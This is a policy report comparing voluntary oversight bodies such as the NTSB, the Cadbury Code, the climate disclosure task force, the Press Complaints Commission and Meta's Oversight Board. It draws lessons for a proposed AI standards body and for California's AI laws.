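By its own count, the Board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and recipients have acted acceptably on more than 80% of those it has closed. The Board itself decides what counts as acceptable. The rate is impressive for a body that can't order anyone to act, but it doesn't measure lives saved. Suppose recipients accept eight cheap recommendations and refuse two expensive ones. The acceptance rate is 80%, even if the two they refused would have prevented most of the deaths.

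Governments can act quickly on recommendations made soon after a disaster. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In March the Board urged the government to close part of a helicopter route near the airport, and the Department of Transportation restricted helicopter traffic there within days.

Only the department is legally required to reply to the Board. In 2017, after a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the Board asked six carmakers to stop drivers from using automated steering in conditions it wasn't designed for. Five replied, but Tesla had still not formally done so more than two years later, and the Board could do little except complain in public. In December 2023, after an investigation by the federal road safety agency, which can order recalls, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United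 States to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers.

### Fifty years for positive train control

Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train when its driver misses a signal or goes too fast. The Board first called for this kind of system after two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, killing four people. It repeated the advice for decades, and in 1990 included the system on its first list of most wanted safety improvements. The railways and their regulator mostly treated the technology as too expensive.

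In September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The commuter train's driver had been sending text messages. Congress was already working on a rail safety bill, and about five weeks after the crash the president signed a law that required positive train control on many main lines by the end of 2015. The railways weren't ready, so Congress extended the deadline. They finished installing the system in December 2020, about half a century after the National Transportation Safety Board first recommended it. The Board counts more than 150 accidents during that period that the system could have prevented, which killed more than 300 people.

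The railways' objection had some basis, because in 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the system would cost roughly twenty times as much as the accidents it would prevent. On those figures, a railway that refused to install it would not have been negligent under the Hand test. The Board was right that the technology would stop these crashes, but its job doesn't include deciding whether the money would save more lives elsewhere. Congress made that decision soon after 25 people had died.

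The Board's overall effect on safety is difficult to isolate. The National Commission reports that major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although flights grew at least tenfold. Some of this decline happened before the Board existed, and better aircraft and a federal aviation regulator also contributed. The Board can still trace some changes to its investigations, as with the helicopter route, which most advisory bodies cannot do.

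### Which of these conditions does AI share?

| | INPO | Responsible Care before certification | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it could do | Inspect and grade plants | Write codes and collect self-assessments | Investigate accidents and recommend changes |
| Who saw its findings | Chief executives, the insurer and, for serious problems, the regulator | The trade association | Everyone |
| What followed a refusal | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance or a call to the regulator | Gentle pressure | A published bad grade |
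| Outcome evidence | Large improvement, with no comparison group | Fewer accidents but no measured cut in pollution | Most recommendations adopted, with no isolated effect on accidents |

Neither INPO's grades nor Responsible Care's self-assessments were public, so publicity doesn't explain the difference in their results. INPO showed its grades to people who could put pressure on a utility, whereas Responsible Care's self-assessments went to an association that was reluctant to punish its members. An AI standards body should therefore consider which insurers, customers and officials will see a bad finding, as well as how much it publishes.

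AI companies share some of the nuclear utilities' fear of a single accident, because a disaster at one laboratory could bring strict laws for all of them. The FTC is already investigating several together. But the blame has not spread evenly so far. Florida, California and eight other states have sued OpenAI, while its main competitors have not faced a similar number of state lawsuits. A developer may even gain if an accident drives a competitor's customers to it. Nuclear utilities had much less to gain from each other's failures, because regulation limited competition between them.

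This also makes peer inspection harder to copy in AI. A nuclear engineer who visited another utility's plant could learn a better maintenance routine without the host losing any customers. An Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would see research worth billions of dollars. An AI body could use permanent inspectors and ban them from working for a developer for some time after they leave, but it would lose much of the practical knowledge that INPO gets from people who do the job every day.

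The United States has no AI regulator comparable to the NRC. Nobody needs a federal licence to train a frontier model, so if a standards body found a serious safety lapse at an AI company, no federal agency could readily shut the company down. An advisory body can still pass its findings to the European Commission, which can now fine developers under the AI Act, or to US state attorneys general, who can sue. But a lawsuit can take years, while the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in the same month that it received reports of operators sleeping on duty.

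AI also has no equivalent of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Developers could create one without waiting for Congress, by pooling money to cover accidents and charging members with bad ratings more. The insurer would need reliable ratings to set its prices, and those hardly exist. Nuclear insurers can study decades of shutdowns and equipment failures, but an AI insurer would have few serious accidents to study, and those would involve models that companies have since replaced. INPO's two-year inspection cycle would be far too slow, because companies could release and replace several generations of models between visits.

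An AI body could more easily copy INPO's distance from lobbying. The National Commission found that the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote drilling standards and also lobbied for oil companies, had increasingly produced standards at the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. Government regulators then used those standards in their own rules, so the rules were weak too. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have views on AI legislation, and their planned Standards Authority would be more credible if it did not lobby for them.

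The duty to reply to NTSB recommendations may be the easiest feature to adopt, because it needs neither a licence nor a long history of accidents. A legislature could require any large AI developer that receives a recommendation from a recognised body to answer publicly within 90 days, with a timetable or its reasons for refusing. Without such a law, the signatories of the Accord could promise to do the same. Tesla's failure to reply is a good argument for the law, because Elon Musk, who signed the Accord for xAI, ran Tesla at the time.

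## What did advisory bodies achieve in company governance, the press and social media?

A government department must reply to the National Transportation Safety Board. British companies listed on the London Stock Exchange have had a similar duty to their shareholders since 1993. They can ignore a voluntary code on how boards should work, but they have to say so in their annual reports and give their reasons. Economists have studied this arrangement closely, and their work is some of the best evidence on whether making companies explain themselves changes what they do.

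### Company boards: the Cadbury Code

Several large British companies collapsed around 1990. Two of them, the wallpaper group Coloroll and the conglomerate Polly Peck, had published apparently healthy accounts beforehand, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury to recommend improvements in financial reporting and accountability.

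The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) contained a short Code of Best Practice, which recommended a clear division of power at the top of a company and at least three non-executive directors, board members who don't help to run the company. The report said that the chairman and the chief executive should, in principle, be different people.

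The committee could not make any company follow the code, but the stock exchange agreed to require each company to state in its annual report whether it complied and give reasons for any departure. The company's auditors would review the statement before publication, though only for provisions they could verify objectively, and would draw attention to any departure the company had failed to disclose. The exchange could publicly censure a company that broke the reporting rule.

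The Cadbury Committee preferred a voluntary code to a law because it thought a law would set only a minimum, which boards would obey to the letter while ignoring its purpose. It also warned companies that legislation would probably follow if they did not support the code.

Some of the drafting was weak. Most non-executive directors were supposed to be independent of the company, but each board could decide whether its own directors met the definition. The committee acknowledged in its report that no company could comply with two other provisions at first, because the guidance they needed had not been written.

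### Did boards replace more failing chief executives?

A board that supervises a company well should replace a chief executive who runs it badly. *The Cadbury Committee, Corporate Performance, and Top Management Turnover* (Dahya, McConnell and Travlos, 2002) tested whether boards did this more often after the code. The study followed a sample of 460 industrial companies from 1989 to 1996 and sorted them by whether they met the code's two main recommendations, on outside directors and on separating the jobs of chairman and chief executive.

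The study used newspaper reports to decide which chief executives had been forced out. It counted a departure as forced if a report said the executive had been fired. It also counted the departure of an executive under 60 if a report said that the executive had resigned or that the company was doing badly, and no report mentioned illness, death or a new job elsewhere. This test is rough because some executives under 60 resign for private reasons that newspapers don't report.

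| Companies | Number | Forced departures in the four years before | Forced departures in the four years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began to comply during the study | 288 | 30 | 58 |
| Complied throughout | 150 | 24 | 20 |
| Never complied | 22 | 3 | 1 |

For companies that began to comply, "before" and "after" are relative to the year they did so. For the others, they are relative to the end of 1992, when the committee published the code.

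Among the companies that changed their boards, the yearly rate of forced departures rose from 2.71% to 4.98%. It did not rise among companies that had complied all along, which makes it less likely that British companies in general had become more willing to force people out. The extra departures were also mostly at poorly performing companies, where they should have been. Forced departures rose from 16 to 31 in the worst-performing quarter of companies and from 8 to 20 in the next quarter. The best-performing quarter had none in either period.

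Dahya and colleagues checked whether the code itself led to the dismissals, since a company in trouble might both adopt the code and dismiss its chief executive to calm its shareholders. On average, the companies that adopted the code had not been doing badly beforehand, and the departures were spread over three years instead of following immediately after adoption.

Their statistics link the change to the rise in outside directors, from 26% to 47% of the board at these companies. This link is only suggestive, because it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Separating the jobs of chairman and chief executive, one of the code's two main recommendations, made no measurable difference. The code also cannot have caused all of the board changes, because 86 of the 288 companies had already begun to comply by the end of December 1992, the month the final code appeared.

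Another study, *Executive turnover in UK firms*, covered 1990 to 1995 and also found that managers faced discipline sooner after Cadbury, but found no evidence that boards were the reason. The code clearly coincided with a large change in who sat on British boards. The evidence also suggests, though less clearly, that those boards became better at dismissing managers.

Dahya and colleagues acknowledge that dismissing more executives does not necessarily make a company more successful either. Dahya and McConnell (2003), in *Board Composition, Corporate Performance, and the Cadbury Committee Recommendation*, later found that companies that added outside directors to meet the committee's recommendation improved their operating performance compared with similar companies. The share prices of the companies adding directors also rose when they announced the appointments. Even so, Dahya and McConnell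 did not endorse compulsory board structures.

### How good were the explanations?

The argument for "comply or explain" is that a company with unusual circumstances can depart from the code and let its shareholders judge its reasons. This works only if companies give real reasons and shareholders read them.

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, examined 245 large non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004, when the Combined Code, an expanded version of Cadbury's code, was in force. They checked 1,286 annual reports against eight provisions each, for a total of 10,288 checks. Companies complied in 8,712 of these, or 85%. The fullest account of the figures is in a discussion paper, Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno's *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2005).

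Compliance rose steadily, from fewer than 10% of the companies meeting all eight provisions in 1998 to 56% by 2004. The biggest gains came where the new code was stricter than Cadbury's. For example, 35% of companies limited executives' notice periods to a year in 1998, and 80% did by 2004.

The explanations were much worse. Companies gave no reason for 17% of their departures from the code, which broke the reporting rule. For most of the others, they gave a reason that any company could have given. Reuters said in 1999 that it had not named a senior independent director because it considered the appointment "to be unnecessary at present". The pest control company Rentokil Initial said that its long contracts were in the company's best interests. Only about two departures in ten came with a specific reason that someone could check, such as BBA's explanation that three of its directors were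 new and needed time to settle in before the board chose one of them as senior independent director. The economists did not assess whether the specific reasons were good ones, so the share of departures with a good reason may be even lower.

Companies also tended to repeat the same poor explanation every year until they complied. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues take this as a sign that shareholders pressed them to comply and paid little attention to their reasons. The supermarket chain Morrison ignored six of the eight provisions for years and had no non-executive directors. Its annual reports disclosed this each year, but shareholders seem to have tolerated it until Morrison bought a competitor, Safeway, in 2004 and issued a series of profit warnings. Morrison appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September.

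The economists suggest a simple way to tell which provisions should stay flexible:

value of flexibility = departures with a specific reason ÷ departures with no reason

The ratio is the number of specific reasons companies gave for departing from a provision, divided by the number of departures they left unexplained. If they gave 12 specific reasons and left 4 departures unexplained, the ratio would be 3, and flexibility would be helping companies with unusual circumstances. At a ratio of a third, it would mainly be helping companies that didn't want to comply. The ratio was below one for three provisions, including the one that a third of the board should be non-executive. Nearly every company already met that provision, so the economists suggest that little would be lost by making it compulsory. An AI standards body could calculate the same ratio for each of its criteria after a few years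 of company statements.

Ten years later, companies still complied with the code more readily than they explained their departures from it. Hinks (2015), in *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*, reports that 94% of companies met all, or all but one or two, of the code's provisions in 2014. The chairman of the Financial Reporting Council credited the system with allowing more demanding standards than hard rules could. He also announced that the council would start examining companies' explanations, a job Cadbury had left to shareholders 22 years earlier.

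The British record suggests that someone should have the job of judging AI companies' explanations. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies will not read every explanation carefully. A standards body could grade each one, or at least publish a list of the companies that gave no reason.

### Climate reporting: supporters and disclosures

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) in 2015. Its members came from banks, insurers, large companies, accounting firms and credit rating agencies. In 2017 they published voluntary recommendations on how companies should tell investors about the risks climate change poses to their business, according to Finextra's *FSB publishes annual progress report on climate-related disclosures*. The recommendations consist of 11 disclosures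 under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets.

The task force's regular status reports counted both the organisations that had declared their support and the disclosures companies had actually made. The number of supporters passed 3,800 in 2022, according to the TCFD (2022), and was more than 4,800 a year later, according to Morrison's *Climate Disclosure (TCFD) Update* (2023). Of the 1,365 companies reviewed in the final report, only 4%, or about 55, made all 11 disclosures for the 2022 financial year.

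| What the status reports counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that declared support | More than 3,800 (2022) | More than 4,800 (2023) |
| Companies making at least 5 of the 11 disclosures | 18% (financial year 2020) | 58% (financial year 2022) |
| Companies making all 11 disclosures | No comparable figure | 4% (financial year 2022) |

The two counts cover different groups, so they don't show that only one supporter in a hundred kept its word. The supporters included regulators, government bodies and others with no such report to write, and the task force chose its 1,365 companies separately. Declaring support was also easier than promising to make all 11 disclosures by a certain date. The number of supporters shows that the recommendations were popular, which probably helped them spread, but it is very weak evidence of what investors could read in a company's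 annual report.

The 4% figure also understates a little how well companies followed the recommendations, which allowed them to leave out some disclosures on strategy and metrics that were not important to their business. A company could therefore follow the recommendations sensibly and still make fewer than 11 disclosures. The FSB's *2023 TCFD Status Report* (2023) shows a rise from 18% to 58% in two years, which is a better measure of progress and impressive for a voluntary standard. Some of the rise probably reflects new rules, because several governments were already using the recommendations in their own reporting requirements. Britain's financial regulator, for example, had begun to require many listed companies to make the disclosures or explain why they had not.

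These figures measure whether a company wrote about a topic, not whether what it wrote was accurate or useful. For its 2022 report, the task force used AI to review the public reports of more than 1,400 companies, according to The Trusted Professional, an accountants' publication. This is a practical way to cover so many documents, but it may count a discussion of climate risk that tells investors nothing. When the task force surveyed asset managers and pension funds, their main complaint was still that companies gave them too little information. The figures also don't show whether any company reduced its emissions, which the recommendations never required.

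The task force disbanded in October 2023, and the IFRS Foundation, the organisation behind the international accounting standards, took over its work. By then, the foundation's newer sustainability standards board had issued a climate standard, IFRS S2, which incorporates all 11 disclosures with minor variations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. IFRS S2 also has no legal force of its own and applies only where a government or regulator adopts it. The FSB's *Achieving consistent and comparable climate-related disclosures* (2024) found that 17 of the 24 member jurisdictions it surveyed had set or proposed disclosure requirements, some of them voluntary, based on the new standards and the task force's recommendations.

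Complete disclosure remained rare. The IFRS Foundation's *New report global progress corporate climate-related disclosures* (2024) reports that 82% of companies made at least one of the disclosures and fewer than 3% made them all. Latham & Watkins reports that the 82% was up from 73% the year before. The task force's last report had found 90% making at least one, but the foundation used a larger sample of 3,814 companies, so the lower figure does not show that companies had started to disclose less. A body that takes over the monitoring of a standard should keep part of the old sample so that readers can compare the results.

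The task force therefore succeeded mainly at drafting. Within about two years, it wrote a list of disclosures short and specific enough for regulators in many countries to adopt with few changes. The Paris signatories have promised to publish their AI evaluations in a standardised format, and they need roughly this kind of list.

### The press: a complaints body without independence

British newspapers set up the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) in 1991, after a government committee warned that they had one last chance to show voluntary regulation could work. Readers could complain to it about breaches of a code of practice on matters such as accuracy and privacy. If the PCC upheld a complaint, the newspaper had to print the ruling. The PCC often negotiated a correction or an apology, but it could not fine a newspaper, award compensation or make anyone give evidence.

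The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) handled many ordinary complaints to people's satisfaction, quickly and for free, but its reputation suffered because of how it dealt with serious misconduct. In 2007 and 2008 the *Daily Express* and its sister papers published stories suggesting that the parents of Madeleine McCann, a missing three-year-old, were responsible for her death. The editor of the *Daily Express* was a member of the PCC at the time. The parents turned to libel law instead of the PCC, and in March 2008 the papers paid £550,000 and apologised on their front pages.

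Phone hacking did much more damage. In January 2007 a court jailed a reporter and a private investigator who worked for the *News of the World*, a Sunday newspaper, for intercepting voicemail messages. The PCC then inquired but did not question the editor, because he had resigned and it considered him outside its authority. In July 2009 *The Guardian* reported that the hacking had gone far beyond one reporter. The PCC inquired again. In November it concluded that it had seen no evidence that the newspaper had misled it, and criticised *The Guardian*'s coverage.

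*The Guardian* was right, and in July 2011 it revealed that the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. The *News of the World* closed within a week, the PCC withdrew its 2009 report, and the prime minister, David Cameron, announced a public inquiry led by a senior judge, Sir Brian Leveson.

Leveson's report, published in November 2012, found that the PCC was "not actually a regulator at all", only a body that handled complaints. Members of the public outnumbered editors on the commission by ten to seven, but it still lacked independence because the newspaper industry chose its chairman, a separate industry body controlled its budget, and a separate committee of serving editors wrote its code.

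Leveson also found that the PCC's powers were too weak and that it had not fully used them. It had done little about phone hacking beyond asking the newspaper questions and accepting the answers. Membership was also voluntary. After the owner of the *Daily Express* withdrew his papers in January 2011, readers could take complaints about them only to the papers themselves or the courts.

The Leveson report recommended a new body, still voluntary but with no serving editors on its board. It could investigate, decide how prominently a newspaper must print a correction or apology, and impose fines of up to 1% of turnover, capped at £1 million. Leveson also wanted someone outside the industry to check that the new body met these conditions. In 2013 the government used a royal charter, a formal document issued in the monarch's name, to create a system for officially recognising press regulators.

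Most large newspaper groups refused to take part because they thought the charter gave politicians a way to interfere with the press. In September 2014 they replaced the PCC with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which has never applied for recognition. A smaller regulator, Impress, gained recognition in 2016, but its members are mostly small and local publishers. *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times* joined neither and handle complaints themselves.

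Parliament had tried to make recognition attractive. A provision in a 2013 law could have made newspapers outside a recognised regulator pay the other side's legal costs even when they won in court. Newspapers called this blackmail. No government brought the provision into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

IPSO improves on the PCC in some ways. It can decide where a newspaper must print a correction and how large it must be, and it can investigate serious, systematic failures and fine a publisher up to £1 million. But it imposed no fines in its first ten years. Its supporters can say the threat of a fine has been enough, and its critics can say a regulator paid for by newspapers will never impose one. Both explanations fit the absence of fines, so an assessor would need to look at IPSO's investigations and at how often the same newspapers repeat breaches.

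The AI companies' planned Standards Authority would share some of the PCC's weaknesses if its founders kept control of the budget and of the committee that writes the standards. A majority of public members would help only if they controlled both. The Authority would also need to check what companies tell it about serious incidents, because the PCC's main error in 2009 was to treat a newspaper's denial as evidence that nothing had happened.

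### Social media: Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created its Oversight Board to review some of its decisions about what people may post. The Board's members are outsiders, including lawyers, academics and former politicians. It published its first rulings in January 2021. It has two quite different powers.

Meta's Oversight Board can make binding rulings on individual cases. If it rules that Meta should restore or remove a post, Meta's rules for the Board require the company to comply within seven days, unless doing so could break the law. Meta is also supposed to apply the ruling to identical posts in the same context, if it is technically able to.

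The Board can also recommend that Meta change a policy. Meta doesn't have to accept, but it must reply publicly within 60 days and say what it will do. The Department of Transportation has a similar duty to answer the National Transportation Safety Board, except that Congress imposed that duty, while Meta accepted its own voluntarily.

A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the Oversight Board's binding rulings and its non-binding recommendations. In January 2023 the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence in a speech streamed on Facebook. Meta left the video up because it considered it newsworthy. In June the Board ruled that Meta had to remove it, and Meta did. The Board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months, but Meta refused in August. Both responses were within the rules, although suspending the accounts would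 have mattered far more than removing a five-month-old video.

The binding power also covers very few people. In 2021 users sent the Board more than a million appeals, and it decided 20 cases. It overturned Meta's decision in 14 of them, but it chooses difficult and important cases, so this rate doesn't apply to Meta's decisions in general. The Board made 86 policy recommendations in the same period, and these could affect far more users than the 20 rulings.

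### How the Board tracks its recommendations

A team at the Board follows each recommendation after Meta has replied. It sorts them into several categories:

- Meta has published information that demonstrates full implementation.
- Published information demonstrates partial implementation.
- Meta reports progress.
- Meta says that it has done the work, or was already doing it, but has published nothing to show this.
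- Meta has declined the recommendation, or changed it into something else.

This is a good system for an assessor to copy because it separates evidence from assurances. By its fifth anniversary, at the end of 2025, the Oversight Board had made more than 300 recommendations. According to the Board, Meta had fully or partly implemented, or was making progress on, about three-quarters of them.

That headline figure combines categories that the Board's system separates. Suppose, with invented figures, that Meta has demonstrably implemented 90 of 300 recommendations in full and 45 in part, and reports progress on another 90. The Board could truthfully say that 75% are implemented or in progress, but only 30% would be demonstrably complete. The other 45 percentage points would be recommendations that Meta had implemented only in part or said it was still working on. A newspaper that reported that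 Meta "follows 75% of the Board's advice" would credit the company with work it might never finish.

Even the strictest category relies partly on Meta. Anyone can check whether Meta has published a rule in clearer language, as the Board asked, but the evidence that it applies the rule more accurately is in Meta's own records. One of the Board's first cases concerned an Instagram post about breast cancer that an automated system had removed for nudity. Meta later improved the system and reported that, over 30 days in early 2023, the system had sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that it would previously have removed. This figure is much better evidence than a statement that the system has improved, because it measures a result, but outsiders can't repeat Meta's count.

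Meta has not always been frank with the Board. In 2021 the Board reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol. It sent the company 46 questions, of which the company declined to answer seven and answered two only in part. The company also told the Board little about "cross-check", a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal. The Board learned much of what it needed to know from *The Wall Street Journal*, which obtained internal documents and revealed that September that the programme covered millions of users. The Board said that the company had not been "fully forthcoming".

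Meta asked the Oversight Board to review its cross-check program. The Board made 32 recommendations in December 2022, and Meta agreed to adopt 26 of them at least partly. Because Meta had to reply to the recommendations, it also had to state which ones it rejected. But without the leaked documents, the Board might not have known what to recommend.

Meta can also make large changes without asking the Board. In January 2025 it announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and looser rules on hateful speech. The Board said in April that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had published nothing to show it had first studied their effects on human rights. A company can answer recommendations reliably and still change its policies in ways its advisory body never considered. An AI body could guard against this by also requiring companies to notify it before they weaken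 a safety policy.

### What each body could require

| Body | What it could require | Where the requirement came from | What a company could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadbury Committee | A public explanation of any departure from its code | The stock exchange's listing rules | Depart from the code and give a poor reason |
| Climate task force | Nothing; it recommended 11 disclosures | Governments and regulators that later adopted them | Declare support and disclose very little, unless a local rule applied |
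| Press Complaints Commission | Publication of its critical ruling; it could only negotiate an apology | The newspapers' own agreement | Leave the system |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Removal or restoration of a post, and a reply to its policy advice | Rules that Meta accepted | Reply that it declines |

The Cadbury Committee had less authority over companies than the PCC had over newspapers, yet it probably changed more. A newspaper owner could leave the PCC and go on selling newspapers. The London Stock Exchange, however, made the Cadbury Code's reporting rule a condition of listing. Few companies would give up their listing to avoid writing a paragraph in the annual report, so the committee did not need the power to punish them.

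An AI standards body could try to do the same. A stock exchange could require listed developers to report each year whether they follow a published safety standard. This would cover Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia among the Accord's signatories, but not developers without listed shares. A government department or a large cloud provider could reach some of these unlisted developers by asking for the same statement before signing a contract.

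The four kinds of requirement also suit different problems. An apology or a printed ruling acknowledges harm to a particular person but comes too late to prevent it. A disclosure lets outsiders compare companies before anything goes wrong, if the format is fixed and someone checks the contents. An explanation is useful when a good company might have a sound reason to depart from a criterion. For example, a small AI developer might be unable to afford two outside testing teams. A reply within a fixed time works best for advice that nobody could have written into a standard beforehand, such as what a company should change after one of its models breaks into someone else's computers.

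## Do voluntary standards lead to binding law or delay it?

A recommendation has the most force when a legislature writes it into law, as several governments did with the climate task force's recommended disclosures. A voluntary standard can make this easier because legislators can start from a text that companies have already tried, and companies that comply may want a law to bind their competitors too.

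Voluntary standards can also delay binding law. Legislators who see an industry policing itself may turn to other problems, and voters may stop pressing them. The companies then keep a standard they can weaken later. Economists have modelled this effect in detail, and political scientists have tested part of it in experiments.

### Doing just enough to avoid a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents the best-known model, which concerns pollution and has three stages. First, companies decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then see what the companies have done and decide whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning is expensive, because consumers have to inform themselves, organise and lobby while the companies lobby against them. Finally, the companies make and sell their products under whatever rules result.

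In simplified form, consumers stay out of politics if

benefit of V ≥ benefit of (V + M) − c

where V is the voluntary cut in pollution, M is the further cut that a law would require, and c is the cost of the campaign.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the companies do nothing and consumers spend $30 million campaigning for a law worth $100 million to them, for a net gain of $70 million. If the companies instead voluntarily make cuts worth $75 million, a campaign could still raise the total to perhaps $102 million, but after spending $30 million on it, consumers would have only $72 million. They do better by accepting the voluntary cuts. The companies also gain if these cuts cost them less than the law and the lobbying would have.

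Companies are most likely to act voluntarily when campaigning for a law is neither very expensive nor nearly free. If a campaign cost more than $100 million, consumers would never start one, and the companies would have no reason to cut anything. If it cost almost nothing, the companies would have to offer nearly as much as the law would require to prevent it, and might prefer to fight. Voluntary action is also more likely when companies can coordinate, because each would rather let its competitors make the cuts. Maxwell and colleagues therefore favour letting an industry agree on voluntary limits, which supports part of Dario Amodei's case for an antitrust waiver.

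In the model, both sides can end up better off than if they had fought over a law, even though the companies cut pollution by less than the law would have required. This result depends on the voluntary cuts being binding once made, for example because the companies have built cleaner equipment into a factory. That assumption fits AI badly, because an AI company can easily rewrite its safety policy, as Anthropic did when it replaced its pledge to pause. If companies reverse their cuts after campaigners have stopped pushing for a law, consumers may end up with much less than the $70 million they could have won. The model also assumes that consumers can see what the companies have done, and with AI they often can't.

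Maxwell and colleagues tested whether companies cut emissions more when they face a greater threat of regulation. They studied seventeen toxic chemicals that American law did not then regulate. Emissions of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States with higher per-capita membership in two conservation groups had lower emissions per dollar of goods shipped, after the researchers controlled for income, population and the possibility that pollution itself affects membership. This is decent evidence that political pressure makes companies act voluntarily, but it doesn't show that their action prevented a law.

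Egorov and Harstad (2017) model how companies, activists and regulators interact over time, and find that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. When there is an active regulator, companies regulate themselves to forestall public regulation, which benefits the companies and harms the activists.

*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) suggests that governments may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has already made binding measures impossible. An observer who sees a voluntary agreement and no law could then wrongly conclude that the agreement prevented the law.

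### Do voluntary promises reduce support for regulation?

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested whether voluntary action changes people's views on regulation. They surveyed environmental activists, government officials and ordinary Americans about six environmental rules. For example, respondents said whether the government should ban the sale of bluefin tuna, then answered again after considering a scenario in which tuna companies voluntarily agreed to stop fishing in some of the waters where the tuna live.

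In each scenario, either all the companies or only half took part, and they promised to leave alone either 40% of the waters (ambitious) or 20% (modest). The table shows how many points support for government regulation fell on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures come from the study's supporting information, and each range covers the separate results for the first, second and third issues people considered.

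| Voluntary scheme | 2,374 people linked to the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group | 1,722 signers of a climate petition | 923 government officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies, ambitious promise | 20 to 21 | 17 to 19 | 11 to 12 |
| All companies, modest promise | 13 to 16 | 10 to 13 | 7 to 10 |
| Half the companies, ambitious promise | 2 to 3 | 1 | 2 or less |
| Half the companies, modest promise | 1 to 3 | None | 2 or less |

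The number of companies making a promise affected support far more than how ambitious the promise was. A modest promise by the whole industry reduced support several times as much as an ambitious promise by half of it. Even committed environmentalists reacted this way. In follow-up experiments on tuna and insecticides, members of the public didn't distinguish between ambitious and modest promises.

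A second survey, of 608 officials, varied the share of companies taking part. The proportion of officials who supported regulation fell by 11 percentage points when every company joined, by 6 points when 95% did, and by 3 points when 75% did. A few companies that refuse to join can therefore deprive the others of much of the political benefit.

Malhotra (2019) also simulated how these shifts in opinion might affect the balance of political forces. Supporters of regulation dominated in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry made a modest promise, and 4% when it made an ambitious one. An industry would therefore get most of the benefit from the modest promise, though nobody has observed this in a real legislature.

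The surveys also have limits. Their scenarios were hypothetical and concerned the environment. Only about 9% of invited officials completed the first survey and about 6% the second, and most worked in local government. Respondents had no reason to doubt that the companies would keep their promises. An assessor who published evidence of broken promises might undo some of the effect. Malhotra argues that the results make outside monitoring more important.

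By contrast, Dana and Nadler's experiments in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* showed that announcing a change in corporate practice, such as selling cage-free eggs, could increase public support for a law requiring it, though the effect differed with people's politics. Some people may treat the announcement as a sign that the problem is real and that companies can afford to fix it. The two sets of results may differ largely because Malhotra and colleagues mostly asked about rules stricter than anything the companies had promised, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring the practice the companies had adopted. If so, a voluntary standard would help turn its own requirements into law but make stricter ones harder to pass.

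For AI, the Malhotra results suggest paying most attention to texts with many signatures and little content. With only six signatories, the Accord may do less to calm legislators than its launch suggested. Eastland cites a Quinnipiac poll from around the time of the signing in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI.

Surveys also suggest that many people want governments in charge. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, respondents on average preferred that governments rather than private bodies have authority over AI. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted AI companies more tended to support strong regulation less, but the link was no longer significant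 after controlling for how risky they thought AI was. A voluntary standard may therefore weaken demand for a law mainly if it persuades people that AI has become less dangerous, and the hacks of 2026 made that difficult.

### California: a veto, a panel and a law

California has the longest record of turning advice on frontier AI into law. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits, build a way to shut down their models and accept clearer liability for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Lawfare, he thought the bill was too sweeping and badly matched to the pace of the technology. The companies had made their White House and Seoul promises by then, but Lawfare doesn't list these among his reasons. This is weak evidence against the idea that voluntary promises led to the veto, since Newsom may not have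 given all his reasons.

Newsom then convened a working group of experts. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* names the group's three leaders: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and prominent opponent of SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group took comments from more than 60 experts.

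*California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (Ramirez, 2025) reports that a California advisory group made four requests of legislators in March 2025. Six months later, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

| The group's request | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|
| Make companies disclose risks and vulnerabilities | Required public frameworks and reports |
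| Have independent third parties evaluate models | Left this out |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protected certain employees |
| Assess whether the government needs a system for warnings about harmful models | Required companies to report serious incidents |

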